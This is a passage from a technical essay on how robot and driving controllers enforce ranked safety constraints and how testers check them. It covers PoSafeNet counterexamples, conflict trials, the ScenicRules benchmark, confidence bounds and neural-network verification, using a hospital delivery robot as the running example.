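The theorem behind PoSafeNet excludes this case by assuming that correcting for one constraint never breaks another when neither is ranked above the other. Then a constraint that holds at one step can fail at a later step only because the layer is correcting for a higher-ranked one. The assumption holds if the two corrections never push the command in opposing directions, which means *AᵢAⱼ*ᵀ ≥ 0. Wong and colleagues argue that constraints that oppose each other should be ranked.

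Yet the left and right lane boundaries, which Wong and colleagues use as an example of constraints with no natural order, push in exactly opposite directions. The theorem's assumption still holds for them as long as some command satisfies both. If the car is moving too fast for any command to do so, the last boundary in the sequence takes priority, even though the designer never ranked it higher. A valid order doesn't prevent this, although Wong and colleagues call hard selection "always safe" because it follows one.

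### Do lower-ranked constraints yield only when necessary?

Wong and colleagues summarise their result by saying that PoSafeNet violates lower-ranked constraints "only when necessary" to enforce higher-ranked ones. The counterexample below is not in their paper, but it uses only their projection formula.

Let *x* be the hospital robot's forward speed and *y* its sideways speed. The lower-ranked constraint, *x* ≥ 1, keeps the robot on schedule. The higher-ranked constraint, *y* ≥ *x*, makes it veer around a person ahead. The network's proposed velocity is (0, 0), which would leave the robot standing still.

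1. The correction for *x* ≥ 1 gives (1, 0).
2. The command now breaks *y* ≥ *x* by 1. Here *A* = (−1, 1) and ‖*A*‖² = 2, so the correction adds (−0.5, 0.5) and gives (0.5, 0.5).

The robot veers as required, but at half the forward speed it needs. The command (1, 1) satisfies both constraints, so they did not conflict and the robot was delayed unnecessarily. The layer missed (1, 1) because its second correction simply moved to the nearest command with *y* ≥ *x*, with no test for whether this undid the first correction.

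This result still satisfies the paper's formal definition, which is weaker than the summary. The definition allows a lower-ranked constraint to fail only when the layer is enforcing a higher-ranked one, and the layer was enforcing *y* ≥ *x* when it broke *x* ≥ 1. The definition therefore doesn't rule out failures caused by a poor correction made while enforcing a higher-ranked constraint.

With a third, lowest-ranked constraint, *x* ≤ 0.6, to limit noise, the same calculation can violate the priority order. The proposal (0, 0) satisfies the noise limit, the correction for *x* ≥ 1 breaks it, and the final correction to (0.5, 0.5) happens to restore it. The robot is then quiet but late, even though punctuality ranks above noise and (1, 1) would have satisfied both higher-ranked constraints. The paper's definition permits this too.

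A hierarchical optimiser would avoid both mistakes. It would first keep only the commands with *y* ≥ *x*, then only those that also have *x* ≥ 1. Of these, the commands with *x* = 1 exceed the noise limit by the least, and (1, 1) is the one nearest the proposal.

Repeating PoSafeNet's corrections would also help in the version with two constraints. A second pass gives (0.75, 0.75), and each further pass halves the remaining shortfall, so after ten passes the robot is within a thousandth of the required speed. This works here because some command satisfies both constraints, so it isn't a general method for ranked constraints that conflict.

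Goel gives a way to detect such failures when the constraints are compatible. A controller can correct for the constraints that the proposal breaks, then check whether the result is the nearest command that satisfies every constraint. In the example with two constraints, the proposal breaks only *x* ≥ 1, and the corrected command (1, 0) fails the check because it breaks *y* ≥ *x*. The controller then tries combinations of constraint boundaries until it finds (1, 1). For a command with two components and *q* constraints, there are at most 1 + *q* + *q*(*q* − 1)/2 combinations, or 56 for ten constraints. A small robot could therefore compute the exact answer, although its designer would still need a rule for constraints that cannot all be satisfied.

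### Three experiments

Wong and colleagues trained PoSafeNet to imitate expert controllers on three tasks. They compared it with a plain network and with three earlier systems, DFBNet, BarrierNet and ABNet, whose safety layers enforce all the constraints together.

In the navigation task, a simulated wheeled robot drove to a goal past three round obstacles. The researchers ran 100 trials from 24 test episodes, adding 10% random noise to the commands. Both versions of PoSafeNet produced a command at every step and never entered an obstacle. Without slack, DFBNet's program stayed solvable in 78% of trials, BarrierNet's in 44% and ABNet's in 35%. DFBNet with slack also completed every trial without entering an obstacle, but on average it finished further from the goal than hard selection (15.4 compared with 10.95) and took more computing time per trial (6.57 seconds compared with 0.28). The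 three obstacles were unranked, so this task tests whether the layer can always find a safe command, but not whether it follows a ranking.

The second task used a simulated two-link arm and ranked its joint limits above keeping its tip away from an obstacle. Both versions of PoSafeNet kept the joint limits in all successful trials. BarrierNet with slack kept them too, but the arm's tip entered the obstacle's safety zone. With PoSafeNet, the lowest obstacle margin was positive, at 0.018 with hard selection and 0.199 with averaging. PoSafeNet therefore satisfied both constraints, and the reported results include no case where it violated the lower-ranked one. The comparison suggests that BarrierNet's violations may have been avoidable, but it doesn't show how PoSafeNet resolves a conflict between the constraints.

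In the third task, a simulated car steered from camera images past two obstacles placed up to 1.5 metres either side of the lane's centre. Avoiding a collision ranked above staying in the lane. The results cover 100 runs, and a negative lane margin means that the car left its lane:

| Controller | Runs with a crash | Time outside the lane | Lowest lane margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoSafeNet, hard selection | 0% | 36.7% | −0.63 |
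| PoSafeNet, averaging | 0% | 19.9% | −0.93 |
| DFBNet | 0% | 37.7% | −2.62 |
| ABNet | 75% | 6.6% | −0.03 |
| BarrierNet | 100% | 0% | 0.07 |
| BarrierNet without lane constraints | 0% | 28.9% | −4.23 |
| ABNet without lane constraints | 0% | 31.4% | −2.24 |
| Plain network | 85% | 1.9% | −1.90 |

DFBNet also avoided every crash, as did BarrierNet and ABNet once the researchers removed the lane constraints, so these results don't show that a controller needs PoSafeNet's ranking to avoid crashes. PoSafeNet's advantage is that it strayed less far from the lane, but with hard selection it spent more time outside the lane than BarrierNet and ABNet did without lane constraints.

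Wong and colleagues also reversed the order so that lane keeping overrode collision avoidance. The car then never left its lane but crashed in 59% of runs. With collision avoidance on top and a fixed order chosen by hand, it never crashed but spent 32% of the time outside the lane. Changing the order thus changed which constraint the car violated, an effect that the navigation and arm results could not show.

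The lowest lane margin was −6.15 with the hand-chosen order and −0.63 with hard selection, although both put collision avoidance first. The ranking alone therefore doesn't determine how far a controller violates the lower-ranked constraint. The results don't show how much of the time outside the lane was necessary to avoid the obstacles. A verifier could estimate this by running a hierarchical optimiser on the same states and comparing its commands with PoSafeNet's.

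In this comparison, the paper describes the hand-chosen version as "always enforcing obstacle avoidance first", which could mislead an engineer because the theorem requires the highest-ranked correction to come last. A controller that followed the description literally would let the lane corrections override collision avoidance. The crash figures fit the theorem's order, but a verifier should confirm the order in the code that runs on the robot.

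Because the driving task may not meet the theorem's condition on unranked constraints, Wong and colleagues call its safety guarantee empirical.

### What the layer assumes

PoSafeNet ranks limits on the present command, while the hospital's document ranks outcomes. For example, a robot moving at 2.1 metres per second when it is 2.5 metres from a person breaks the barrier condition, even if it touches no one. Like the consequence engine, the layer may also fail to predict a conflict that its present command will cause. Following its order therefore doesn't guarantee the best outcome under the hospital's ranking over a whole delivery.

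The barrier condition relies on a correct model of motion, although small errors need not be disastrous. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) studies how well the guarantee holds when the real motion differs from the model. Suppose the hospital robot always drives at the highest speed that *u* ≤ *h* permits, and a sloping floor adds 0.1 metres per second towards a stationary person. The robot settles 0.4 metres from the person instead of 0.5. If the person is walking towards the robot at 1 metre per second and the model treats them as stationary, the robot backs away too slowly and they collide.

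Training also affects how cautious the layer is. PoSafeNet uses *α*(*h*) = *κh* and learns *κ* together with the network. With *κ* = 1 the robot may approach at 2 metres per second when *h* is 2, but with *κ* = 3 it may approach at 6. The order of the corrections is the same in both cases, so a verifier has to record the learned *κ* as well as the order.

The projection formula doesn't limit the size of a command, so a correction may require harder braking than the wheels can deliver. Adding the braking limit as a final correction would produce a feasible command but could undo the earlier collision correction. For linear systems, Mousavi and colleagues derive conditions under which the safety constraints and motor limits remain compatible, which a designer can use to keep the robot in states where this problem doesn't arise.

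Wong and colleagues leave the choice of partial order to the designer and acknowledge that it may require expert knowledge. The layer enforces a mistaken order as reliably as a correct one. They also acknowledge that suitable constraints may be unavailable in unstructured environments and that the method doesn't directly handle random motion.

Finally, the layer needs the positions of the obstacles. In Wong and colleagues' method, a neural network can infer the robot's state from its sensors, and the layer then applies its corrections to that estimate. If the camera misses a person in a white coat, the layer has no constraint for that person, and its last correction is for something else.

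## How do you test whether the lower-priority routine gives way?

A tester can put the robot in a situation where two constraints conflict and record which one it breaks. This doesn't require access to the controller's code or weights, so it also works for a trained network with no identifiable arbitration. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from real roads. A scooter rider fell in front of a Waymo car, which swerved out of its lane and almost into oncoming traffic, so lane keeping gave way to avoiding a collision. A Tesla drove into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, so staying on the correct side of the road gave way to passenger comfort. Each case shows only one choice in one situation, so to learn whether a robot follows a ranking, the tester has to vary the conflict and see whether the choice stays the same.

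### Testing one pair

Suppose a hospital wants to check that its robot ranks staying in the permitted zone above punctuality. The test has five steps:

1. Choose the pair, and write down how to measure each constraint and which one should give way. If the designers left the pair unranked, there is nothing to test.
2. Construct a conflict state. A parked trolley could block the corridor, so that the robot must either wait for someone to move it or cross 2 metres of restricted floor. Start the run well before the robot reaches the trolley, so that the trial includes its earlier decisions.
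3. Vary the lower-ranked demand and keep the higher-ranked one fixed. The shortcut stays at 2 metres, while the expected wait rises from 1 minute to 5, 15, 60 and 240.
4. Record which constraint the robot breaks and by how much. Repeat each setting with small changes in position and lighting, because the policy may choose at random or react to irrelevant details.
5. Run control cases with no conflict. Move the trolley aside to leave a gap inside the zone, and check that the robot now satisfies both constraints.

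The third step distinguishes a strict ranking from a weighted sum. Suppose a robot adds a penalty of 10 per metre outside the zone to a penalty of 1 per minute of delay. A shortcut that goes 2 metres outside the zone then has a penalty of 20, so the robot waits when the delay is 1, 5 or 15 minutes but takes the shortcut when it is 60 or 240. A tester who stopped at 15 minutes would wrongly conclude that the zone came first. The tester should also fix the violation at the smallest size that counts. With a shortcut of 0.2 metres, the penalty is only 2, and the same robot would fail at 5 minutes.

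The robot must also sense what the tester varies. If its policy receives no estimate of the waiting time, it cannot distinguish the five settings, so the test effectively covers only one.

The first control checks whether the robot waits only when it has to. A robot that stops at every obstacle passes all the conflict trials, because waiting is correct in each one, but it also waits unnecessarily when the trolley leaves a gap. The second control checks whether punctuality affects the robot at all. If two clear routes lie inside the zone, the robot should take the shorter one. A robot that ignores the deadline would also pass the conflict trials, but its results would not show that punctuality had given way.

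### Conflicts among three constraints

Testing every pair can still miss conflicts. Suppose a person steps out in front of the robot, which has three options:

| Action | Do not strike a person | Stay in the zone | Deliver on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | kept | kept | broken |
| Swerve | kept | broken | kept |
| Carry on | broken | kept | kept |

No action satisfies all three constraints, but for each pair, one of these actions satisfies both. A tester looking for states where two constraints conflict would therefore leave this corridor out. The ranking requires the robot to brake, and only a test of all three constraints together shows whether it does.

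Lower-ranked demands can also combine to outweigh a higher-ranked one. Suppose the robot minimizes the sum of fixed penalties, with 10 for striking a person, 6 for leaving the zone and 5 for being late. It passes every pairwise test because each penalty is larger than those ranked below it. But if it can avoid striking the person only by leaving the zone and arriving late, those two penalties total 11, which is more than 10, so it strikes the person.

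A strict ranking of 19 rules has 171 pairs. If each rule can also conflict with any combination of the rules below it, there are 524,268 possible conflicts. For a weighted sum, 18 tests would be enough, each setting one rule against all the rules below it at once, because a smaller combination never has a larger penalty. A neural network may fail on a smaller combination even if it passes on the largest, so testers also need to sample the smaller combinations.

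### Was a better action available?

When the robot breaks a high-ranked constraint, the tester has to show that it could have avoided doing so. In *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025) automate this judgment for a single unsafe condition, such as a collision. They call a state safe if some policy is certain to avoid the unsafe condition from there, whatever the random outcomes of its actions. A state is a bug if it is safe but the tested policy can reach the unsafe condition from it. A fault is a single decision that can take the system from a safe state to an unsafe one.

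Bugs need to be distinguished from faults because a bad decision makes every earlier safe state on the run a bug. If a car accelerates into a wall, the state in which it turned a corner 27 steps earlier is also a bug, even if turning was the right decision. The fault is the decision after which no policy could guarantee avoiding the wall.

Their method first looks for an unsafe run by steering the random outcomes towards the unsafe condition. It then works backwards along the run and searches for a safe alternative policy at each state, reusing its results for later states.

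Suppose the hospital robot drives at 2 metres per second, decides every half second, and carries on until it hits a person. It needs 2 metres to stop but only 1 metre to swerve out of the zone:

| Distance to the person | Can it still brake in time? | Can it still swerve? |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m | yes | yes |
| 2.5 m | yes | yes |
| 1.5 m | no | yes |
| 0.5 m | no | no |

The fault is the decision to carry on at 1.5 metres if the unsafe condition is striking the person, or the decision to carry on at 2.5 metres if the condition is striking the person or leaving the zone. Carrying on at 2.5 metres created a conflict between the two constraints. The decision at 1.5 metres is the priority violation because it resolved that conflict wrongly.

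Jain and colleagues do not test rankings, but a tester could extend their method to do so. If a run breaks a constraint, the tester would define the unsafe condition as breaking that constraint or any higher-ranked one that the run kept. A safe alternative would then show that the robot could have kept the constraint without breaking any of those higher-ranked ones.

They tested the method on neural-network policies for planning puzzles, simulated trucks and control problems such as balancing a pole. Their most effective search found at least one fault in 86% of the unsafe runs, and almost always exactly one. An unsafe run must contain a fault if some policy could have guaranteed safety from its starting state. So each remaining run either started in a state where no policy could guarantee safety, or was too hard for the search to settle within its limits. The search usually confirmed a fault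 in a fraction of a second, but proving that no safe alternative exists can take much longer.

They also asked whether a safe policy exists that differs from the tested one in at most one decision per run. If so, designers can fix that failure by changing a single decision. If not, the state may still be a bug, because a safe policy might need several changes.

*Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* tests a full ranking. It rejects a recorded trajectory if the tester can find a controller whose trajectory violates the ranking less. The search uses the movements of every other road user over the whole run, so a car may fail for not swerving before a pedestrian had given any sign of stepping out. Jain and colleagues require the alternative policy to work for every possible outcome, so they don't penalise a robot for failing to guess what would happen. However, they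 assume that the policy can observe the full state. A robot whose camera missed the person would still be at fault by their definition, and the tester would have to trace the fault to the camera separately.

A simpler search can often find a better action too. The planner that Veer and colleagues built to follow ranked driving rules compares 7,776 combinations of acceleration and steering in less than 0.04 seconds. If one of them ranks above what the car did, and the model of the car's motion is right, the car could have done better. The tester learns little if none does, because a better trajectory may lie between those the planner tried.

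### Using a ranking to guide the search

When runs break several rules, the tester needs the ranking to decide which run is worse. Censi and colleagues, who introduced rulebooks, give an example where a collision is the right outcome. A car is going too fast to stop before an obstacle in its lane, and swerving would take it into an oncoming vehicle. Their rulebook puts avoiding collisions where the car is at fault above avoiding collisions that others cause, so the car should hit the obstacle. A tester who counted every collision as a failure would mark this correct choice as wrong.

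They also prove that designers can add a rule at the very bottom of a rulebook, or rank two previously unranked rules, without reversing any earlier preference between runs. Adding a rule higher up can reverse those preferences, so the tester would have to judge the old runs again.

Conflicts can be rare, so testers use falsification, a guided search for situations in which the system breaks its specification. Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021) used rulebooks to guide this search in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*. A program in the Scenic language describes a scene with ranges for its details, such as another car's speed. The VerifAI toolkit picks a value from each range, runs the simulation and uses the result to choose the next values. It divides each range into intervals and favours those that have produced failures, while still trying intervals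 it has rarely sampled. The rulebook determines which failures count as the worst so far.

In one experiment, five other vehicles approached a junction at the same time as the tested car, which had to stay at least 5 metres from each. With the five distance requirements ranked, the search found failures on four when it ran one simulation at a time and on all five when it ran simulations in parallel. Without a ranking, it found failures on three when it ran one simulation at a time and on four when it ran them in parallel. An older search method found no failures when the researchers combined the requirements into a single objective that failed only if all five did.

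This shows that a ranking can help a search find worse situations, but not whether the car followed the ranking, because the vehicles were interchangeable and their order only guided the search.

### The ScenicRules benchmark

Chang and colleagues turned this approach into a benchmark with 19 driving rules. Each rule has a formula for checking whether a run breaks it and a score for how badly. The rules cover collisions, staying on the road, clearance from others, speed, lane keeping, progress and comfort. There are more than 10³⁵ ways to rank 19 rules, so they sorted the rules into seven groups and ranked the groups. Users can reorder the groups to suit the situation, for example by ranking progress above the rules on road position for an ambulance on duty.

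To compare runs, they give each rule an error weight of 2ᵐ, where *m* is the number of rules ranked below it. In their example, avoiding collisions ranks first (weight 8), another rule ranks second (weight 4), and two rules tie for last (weight 1 each). A run that breaks the collision rule and one of the bottom rules, clearance on the right, has an error value of 8 + 1 = 9. A run that breaks the other three rules without a collision has an error value of 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, less than the 8 for a collision alone.

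The benchmark has 200 common scenarios and 27 near-accident ones. The researchers chose the common scenarios from 4,848 combinations of manoeuvres and positions, so that each combination they left out differs from a chosen one in at most two features. They based the near-accident scenarios on collision reports from the California Department of Motor Vehicles. A language model turned summaries of the reports into Scenic programs, most of which needed only minor corrections.

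They tested two drivers in a simulator called MetaDrive. The first is a rule-based planner that follows a given trajectory. The second is a neural network trained with a common reinforcement learning method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and supplied with the simulator. The search tried 30 sets of values per scenario, or 6,810 simulations for each driver. The error values below run from 0, when a run breaks no rules, to 1, when it breaks all of them:

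| Scenarios | Driver | Mean error value | Runs that broke any rule | Distinct combinations of broken rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | Rule-based | 0.127 | 76.6% | 168 |
| Common, vehicles only | PPO | 0.134 | 96.9% | 205 |
| Common, with pedestrians | Rule-based | 0.124 | 86.4% | 291 |
| Common, with pedestrians | PPO | 0.161 | 97.7% | 350 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | Rule-based | 0.470 | 99.3% | 144 |
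| Near-accident, vehicles only | PPO | 0.252 | 96.5% | 100 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | Rule-based | 0.265 | 98.0% | 32 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | PPO | 0.105 | 92.7% | 40 |

The trained driver broke rules more often in the common scenarios but had much lower error values in the near-accident ones. The fourth column includes runs in which the car broke only a comfort rule, so the 96.9% is not a crash rate.

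It isn't a rate of priority violations either, because the error value doesn't account for whether the driver had a better option. In one scenario, the tested car goes straight through a junction while an oncoming car turns left. In one run it fails to yield and collides. In another it swerves and avoids the collision, but breaks the rules on lane keeping, staying on the road and staying on the correct side. Both runs count as failures. If swerving was the only way to avoid the collision, the second run followed the ranking, but if the car could have braked, it broke three rules needlessly. A tester could find out whether there was a better option by running a search like Jain and colleagues' on each failure.

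The error value also doesn't measure severity. In the four-rule example, a light touch and a high-speed crash both add 8, although the collision rule has its own score based on kinetic energy. Averaging hides further differences, because a driver that collides in one of two runs and breaks no rules in the other has the same mean, 4, as a driver that breaks only the second rule in both runs.

### Choosing the rules and their formulas

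Chang and colleagues checked their ranking against an existing dataset in which people compared pairs of driving trajectories. The ranking matched the annotators' overall preference in about 81% of comparisons. Individual annotators typically agreed with the overall preference about 84% of the time, so a fixed ranking could hardly do much better. They left out the rules on progress and comfort because of limits in the dataset.

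Fitting a separate order of groups to each scenario raised agreement to about 86%. In one scenario, several pedestrians walk close to the car. The default ranking places a trajectory that moves away from them higher, but most annotators preferred the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the lack of clearance. Chang and colleagues suggest distinguishing violations that the car causes from those that others cause. These results help assess whether the written ranking is a good one, and they don't depend on what the two tested drivers did.

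Changing a rule's formula can change the result of a comparison even when the ranking stays the same. The default rule for staying on the correct side of the road covers the whole car. When the researchers checked only the car's centre, the preferred trajectory changed in 69 comparisons, and agreement with people fell from 81% to 79%. Another change redefined which vehicles count as in front, left or right. It altered only 23 preferences, but in 251 comparisons a different rule decided the outcome. Two formulas that agree on nearly every preference would therefore give a tester different answers, in many comparisons, about which constraint gave way.

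The hospital also has to choose between the two formulas. If its robot is 60 centimetres wide and 20 centimetres of it cross the boundary, the robot has left the zone under one formula but not under the other. The tester should fix the formula before the trials, because otherwise they could choose the one that the robot passes.

Formulas also need checking for mistakes. In the published list, the formula for the rule on time to collision with other vehicles uses acceleration instead, and is almost the same as the formula for the rule before it. This is probably a copying error, but anyone who implemented the formula as printed would measure the wrong quantity.

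### Certifying preferences with a few questions

A few questions may replace thousands of trials if the tester can assume enough about how the robot makes decisions. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) look for the smallest set of questions that shows whether a robot's preferences match a person's. A robot passes this test if and only if its policy is optimal under the person's reward function.

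They assume that the robot is rational, meaning that it always maximises some reward. They also assume that this reward is a weighted sum of features that the person and the robot share. Each question asks which of two trajectories the robot prefers. If it prefers *B* to *A*, its weights *w* must satisfy

*w* · (Φ(*B*) − Φ(*A*)) > 0,

where Φ adds up the features along a trajectory. Each answer rules out some weights, and the test is complete when all the weights that remain lead to the right behaviour.

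Suppose the hospital robot would rather wait 20 minutes than cross 1 metre of restricted floor. Its penalty per metre must then be more than 20 times its penalty per minute, so it would also wait 10 minutes to avoid 1 metre, or 40 minutes to avoid 2. None of this follows without the assumptions, and a neural network that waits 20 minutes in one trial might not wait 10 in the next.

In a small grid world with a goal, ordinary squares and water, two questions were enough to certify any robot that met the assumptions. In a driving simulation, Brown and colleagues asked a simulated person for 100 preferences and reduced them to a six-question test that classified robots with 100% accuracy. A pilot study with real people's preferences produced a test with 72% accuracy.

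The assumptions fit strict priority poorly. The answer about 20 minutes doesn't show that the robot would wait 30. Finite weights can reproduce strict priority only when violations are bounded, so the test can certify a ranking only where delays have a known limit. Many trained policies also can't be queried about trajectories, because they only produce actions. Brown and colleagues show that observing a policy's actions can never be enough to certify an exact match, since a policy that acted correctly once may act differently in the same state next time. They offer approximate tests for such policies, but these may pass a robot that should fail. One picks states where the best action is much better than the average one, which would also be a reasonable way to look for important conflict states.

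### How many trials without a failure?

If a robot resolves conflicts wrongly with probability *p*, the chance that it makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate after *n* trials without a mistake, which is approximately 3/*n*. For 300 trials the limit is about 1%, because a robot with a 1% failure rate would get through all 300 without a mistake only about 5% of the time. Lowering the limit to 0.01% requires about 30,000 trials without a mistake.

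If the robot fails once in 300 trials, the limit rises to about 1.6%. To bring it back to 1%, the tester would need about 475 trials in total, with no further failures.

The trials must be independent and represent the conflicts that the robot will meet. If the policy and the simulator are deterministic, running the same corridor 300 times counts as only one trial. The limit also applies only to the kind of conflict tested, so testing each of the hospital's three pairs 300 times would take 900 trials.

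Testing the robot in conflict states can establish a low mistake rate with fewer trials than watching ordinary deliveries. Suppose one delivery in 10,000 involves a conflict. If the robot resolves at most 1% of conflicts wrongly, it makes at most one such mistake per million deliveries. To establish the same limit from ordinary deliveries, the hospital would need to observe about 3 million without a mistake. However, the calculation from conflict tests depends on a separate estimate of how often conflicts occur.

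This calculation doesn't apply to falsification, because the search chooses its trials to find failures. Suppose another car's speed can be anywhere from 7 to 10 metres per second, and the tested car fails only when that speed is above 9.5. Random sampling would find a failure in about 17% of trials. A guided search that takes 80% of its samples from above 9.5 would find one in about 80% of trials, although the tested car is the same. Viswanadha and colleagues therefore computed confidence intervals only for a sampling method that spreads its trials almost evenly. Those intervals still describe the failure rate under even sampling of the chosen ranges, and traffic may rarely contain such speeds.

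The percentages in the ScenicRules table likewise depend on how the search chose its samples. The search also adapted to each driver's failures, so the two drivers faced different situations and their scores can't be compared directly. When a guided search finds no failures in *n* trials, the 3/*n* limit on the failure rate doesn't apply, because each trial depends on the results of earlier ones. To estimate a rate, the tester has to draw a separate random sample after the search.

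### Retraining on the failures

Designers can use the failures to improve the policy. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which a regulator tests a policy without seeing inside it, scores it on several rules, and tells the designers what to improve. The designers then change the rewards and retrain the policy. The regulator weights the rules by importance, so the process doesn't enforce strict priority.

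The researchers tried this on a racing game and a small wheeled robot, the TurtleBot3. These are the results in simulation:

| Rule | Runs that satisfied it before | After | Worst violation before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing: keep to the speed limit | 30% | 83% | −12 | −10 |
| Racing: return to the track promptly | 8% | 99% | −19 | −19 |
| Racing: finish a sharp turn before accelerating | 87% | 95% | −2.14 | −2.14 |
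| Robot: avoid long, sharp turns | 9% | 36% | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Robot: reach the goal in time | 18% | 54% | −1.66 | −0.88 |
| Robot: move away from obstacles | 45% | 67% | −0.23 | −0.22 |

The gains average 39.5 percentage points. The paper reports 43.8, apparently because one caption gives a gain of 53 points for the rule on sharp turns, although its own figures show 27. For three of the six rules, the worst violation did not change. The retrained racing policy left the track for too long in only 1% of runs, but that failure was as severe as before. Rare failures matter most for strict priority, but Sakano and colleagues say that their method does not address rare events or how well the runs cover possible situations.

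The change in rewards also affects how to interpret the racing results, because the original reward included a term for minimising lap time and the new formula doesn't. A driver with less reason to hurry will break the speed limit less often, but this doesn't show that it would slow down if it still had that reason. To test the ranking, a tester would have to keep the lap-time term and check that the driver obeys the speed limit when the two conflict.

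The researchers tested the racing policy on the same track before and after retraining. A policy can improve on the cases it was trained on without improving on others, so a retest needs new cases. Retraining also produces a different policy, so the old policy's record of failure-free trials no longer applies. The hospital could give its designers the failures from half of its corridors and reserve the other corridors for the retest. It should also rerun the conflicts that the old policy handled correctly, in case the new one gets them wrong. If the robot fails in the reserved corridors and the designers train on those failures too, the next retest needs corridors they haven't used.

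## Can inspection of a trained network establish the ordering?

A proof based on a trained network's weights can establish the ordering within stated limits. The weights determine what the network does for every input, so a verifier who has them can look for a proof that also covers inputs no one has tested. Such a proof treats the network as one large formula and concerns only its output. Researchers also study what a network's internal parts represent and do. This helps to explain failures, but it has not established an ordering for any robot policy discussed here.

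### What a proof has to show

Suppose the hospital robot's network receives the distance *d* to the nearest person, in metres, and the delay *t*, in minutes, and returns a forward speed. The higher-ranked constraint limits the speed to *d* metres per second. The property to prove is

speed(*d*, *t*) ≤ *d* for every *d* from 0 to 5 and every *t* from 0 to 240.

Standing still always satisfies this limit, so any breach is a priority violation. The proof covers every delay up to 240 minutes, while a tester can try only some of them.

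A robot that never moves also has this property, so the verifier must separately rule out needless violations of the lower-ranked constraint. Suppose that constraint requires a speed of at least 0.5 metres per second to stay on schedule. Moving more slowly is acceptable when someone is less than half a metre away, because no speed then satisfies both constraints. The verifier must therefore show that whenever the network commands a speed below 0.5 metres per second, no available speed would have satisfied both. The network's weights alone are not enough to prove this, because they don't show what other commands would have led to.

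For limits on the present command, a tool can treat the alternative speed as an extra input and search for a distance, a delay and an alternative speed that satisfies both constraints when the network's own speed doesn't. For limits over a whole delivery, the tool would have to find an alternative plan that works whatever other people do. This is much harder, because the tool must check the plan against every possible course of events.

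### A network small enough to check by hand

Leave out the delay, and suppose the network computes speed = min(1, 0.8*d*). Many networks consist largely of ReLU units, which add up their weighted inputs and a constant, then output the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Two such units are enough here:

*p* = max(0, *d*), *q* = max(0, 0.8*d* − 1), speed = 0.8*p* − *q*.

Up to 1.25 metres, *q* is 0 and the speed is 0.8*d*. Beyond that, *q* cancels any further increase and the speed stays at 1. The network therefore has two linear pieces. The margin, *d* minus the speed, is also linear on each piece, so its smallest value on each piece is at an endpoint. The margin is 0 at 0 metres, 0.25 at 1.25 metres and 4 at 5 metres. None of these values is negative, so these three checks prove that the speed stays within the limit at every distance from 0 to 5 metres.

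The same network sacrifices a constraint needlessly at every distance from 0.5 metres up to 0.625. At 0.6 metres, for example, it drives at 0.48 metres per second, although 0.5 would satisfy both constraints.

Now suppose training leaves a spike, so that between 0.51 and 0.53 metres the speed rises by up to 0.5 and falls back again. Three more ReLU units can produce it:

50 max(0, *d* − 0.51) − 100 max(0, *d* − 0.52) + 50 max(0, *d* − 0.53).

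A tester who tries every 0.1 metres from 0 to 5 records 51 passes, because the whole spike lies between 0.5 and 0.6. Testing random distances would find a failure only about once in 300 attempts. A proof must also check the ends of the new pieces, one of which is at 0.52 metres. The speed there is 0.416 + 0.5 = 0.916, well above the limit, so the proof attempt fails and returns 0.52 as a counterexample.

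This bad command alone would not cause a collision. If the robot chooses a new speed every 0.1 seconds, it moves 9 centimetres closer and then slows to about 0.34 metres per second. The property covers only single commands, so a verifier also needs an argument about how a series of commands moves the robot.

### Solvers and bounds

Listing the pieces by hand soon becomes impossible. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, so *n* units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. In 2017, researchers verified properties of networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network has 300 ReLU units, and so up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. The researchers' solver leaves a unit's state undecided for as long as possible, so it never has to list most of the combinations.

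Other tools calculate bounds on the output. The simplest method passes a range of values through the network. In the two-unit example, *d* lies between 0 and 5, so *p* lies between 0 and 5 and *q* between 0 and 3. The method treats *p* and *q* as independent, although both depend on *d*, so it shows only that the speed lies between −3 and 4. This doesn't prove that the speed stays within the limit, which can be as low as 0. Splitting the range of distances into shorter intervals helps at larger distances but can't complete the proof near 0. For an interval from 0 to *b*, the upper bound on the speed is at least 0.8*b*, which exceeds the limit of 0 at *d* = 0.

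A better method keeps each bound as a formula in *d*. Here *p* = *d*, so the margin is *d* − 0.8*d* + *q* = 0.2*d* + *q*. Since *q* is never negative, the margin is at least 0.2*d*, which proves the limit in one step.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the current tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, propagates linear bounds through the network. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases, such as a unit being on or off, and bounds each case separately. A tool can report a proof, a counterexample, or no result within the time limit, which leaves open whether the network has the property being checked.

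The competition's networks vary greatly in size:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of neural controllers | 275 | 6 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Approximations of controllers | 203,000 | 4 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 |

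Researchers proposed these networks as problems for the tools, and being listed doesn't mean that any tool proved something about a network. The controllers are among the smaller entries. By comparison, π0.5, a general-purpose robot policy, has about 3 billion parameters, more than 20 times as many as VGGNet16. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) observe in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that the growing complexity that made learned policies useful also seems to limit how much confidence anyone can establish in them.

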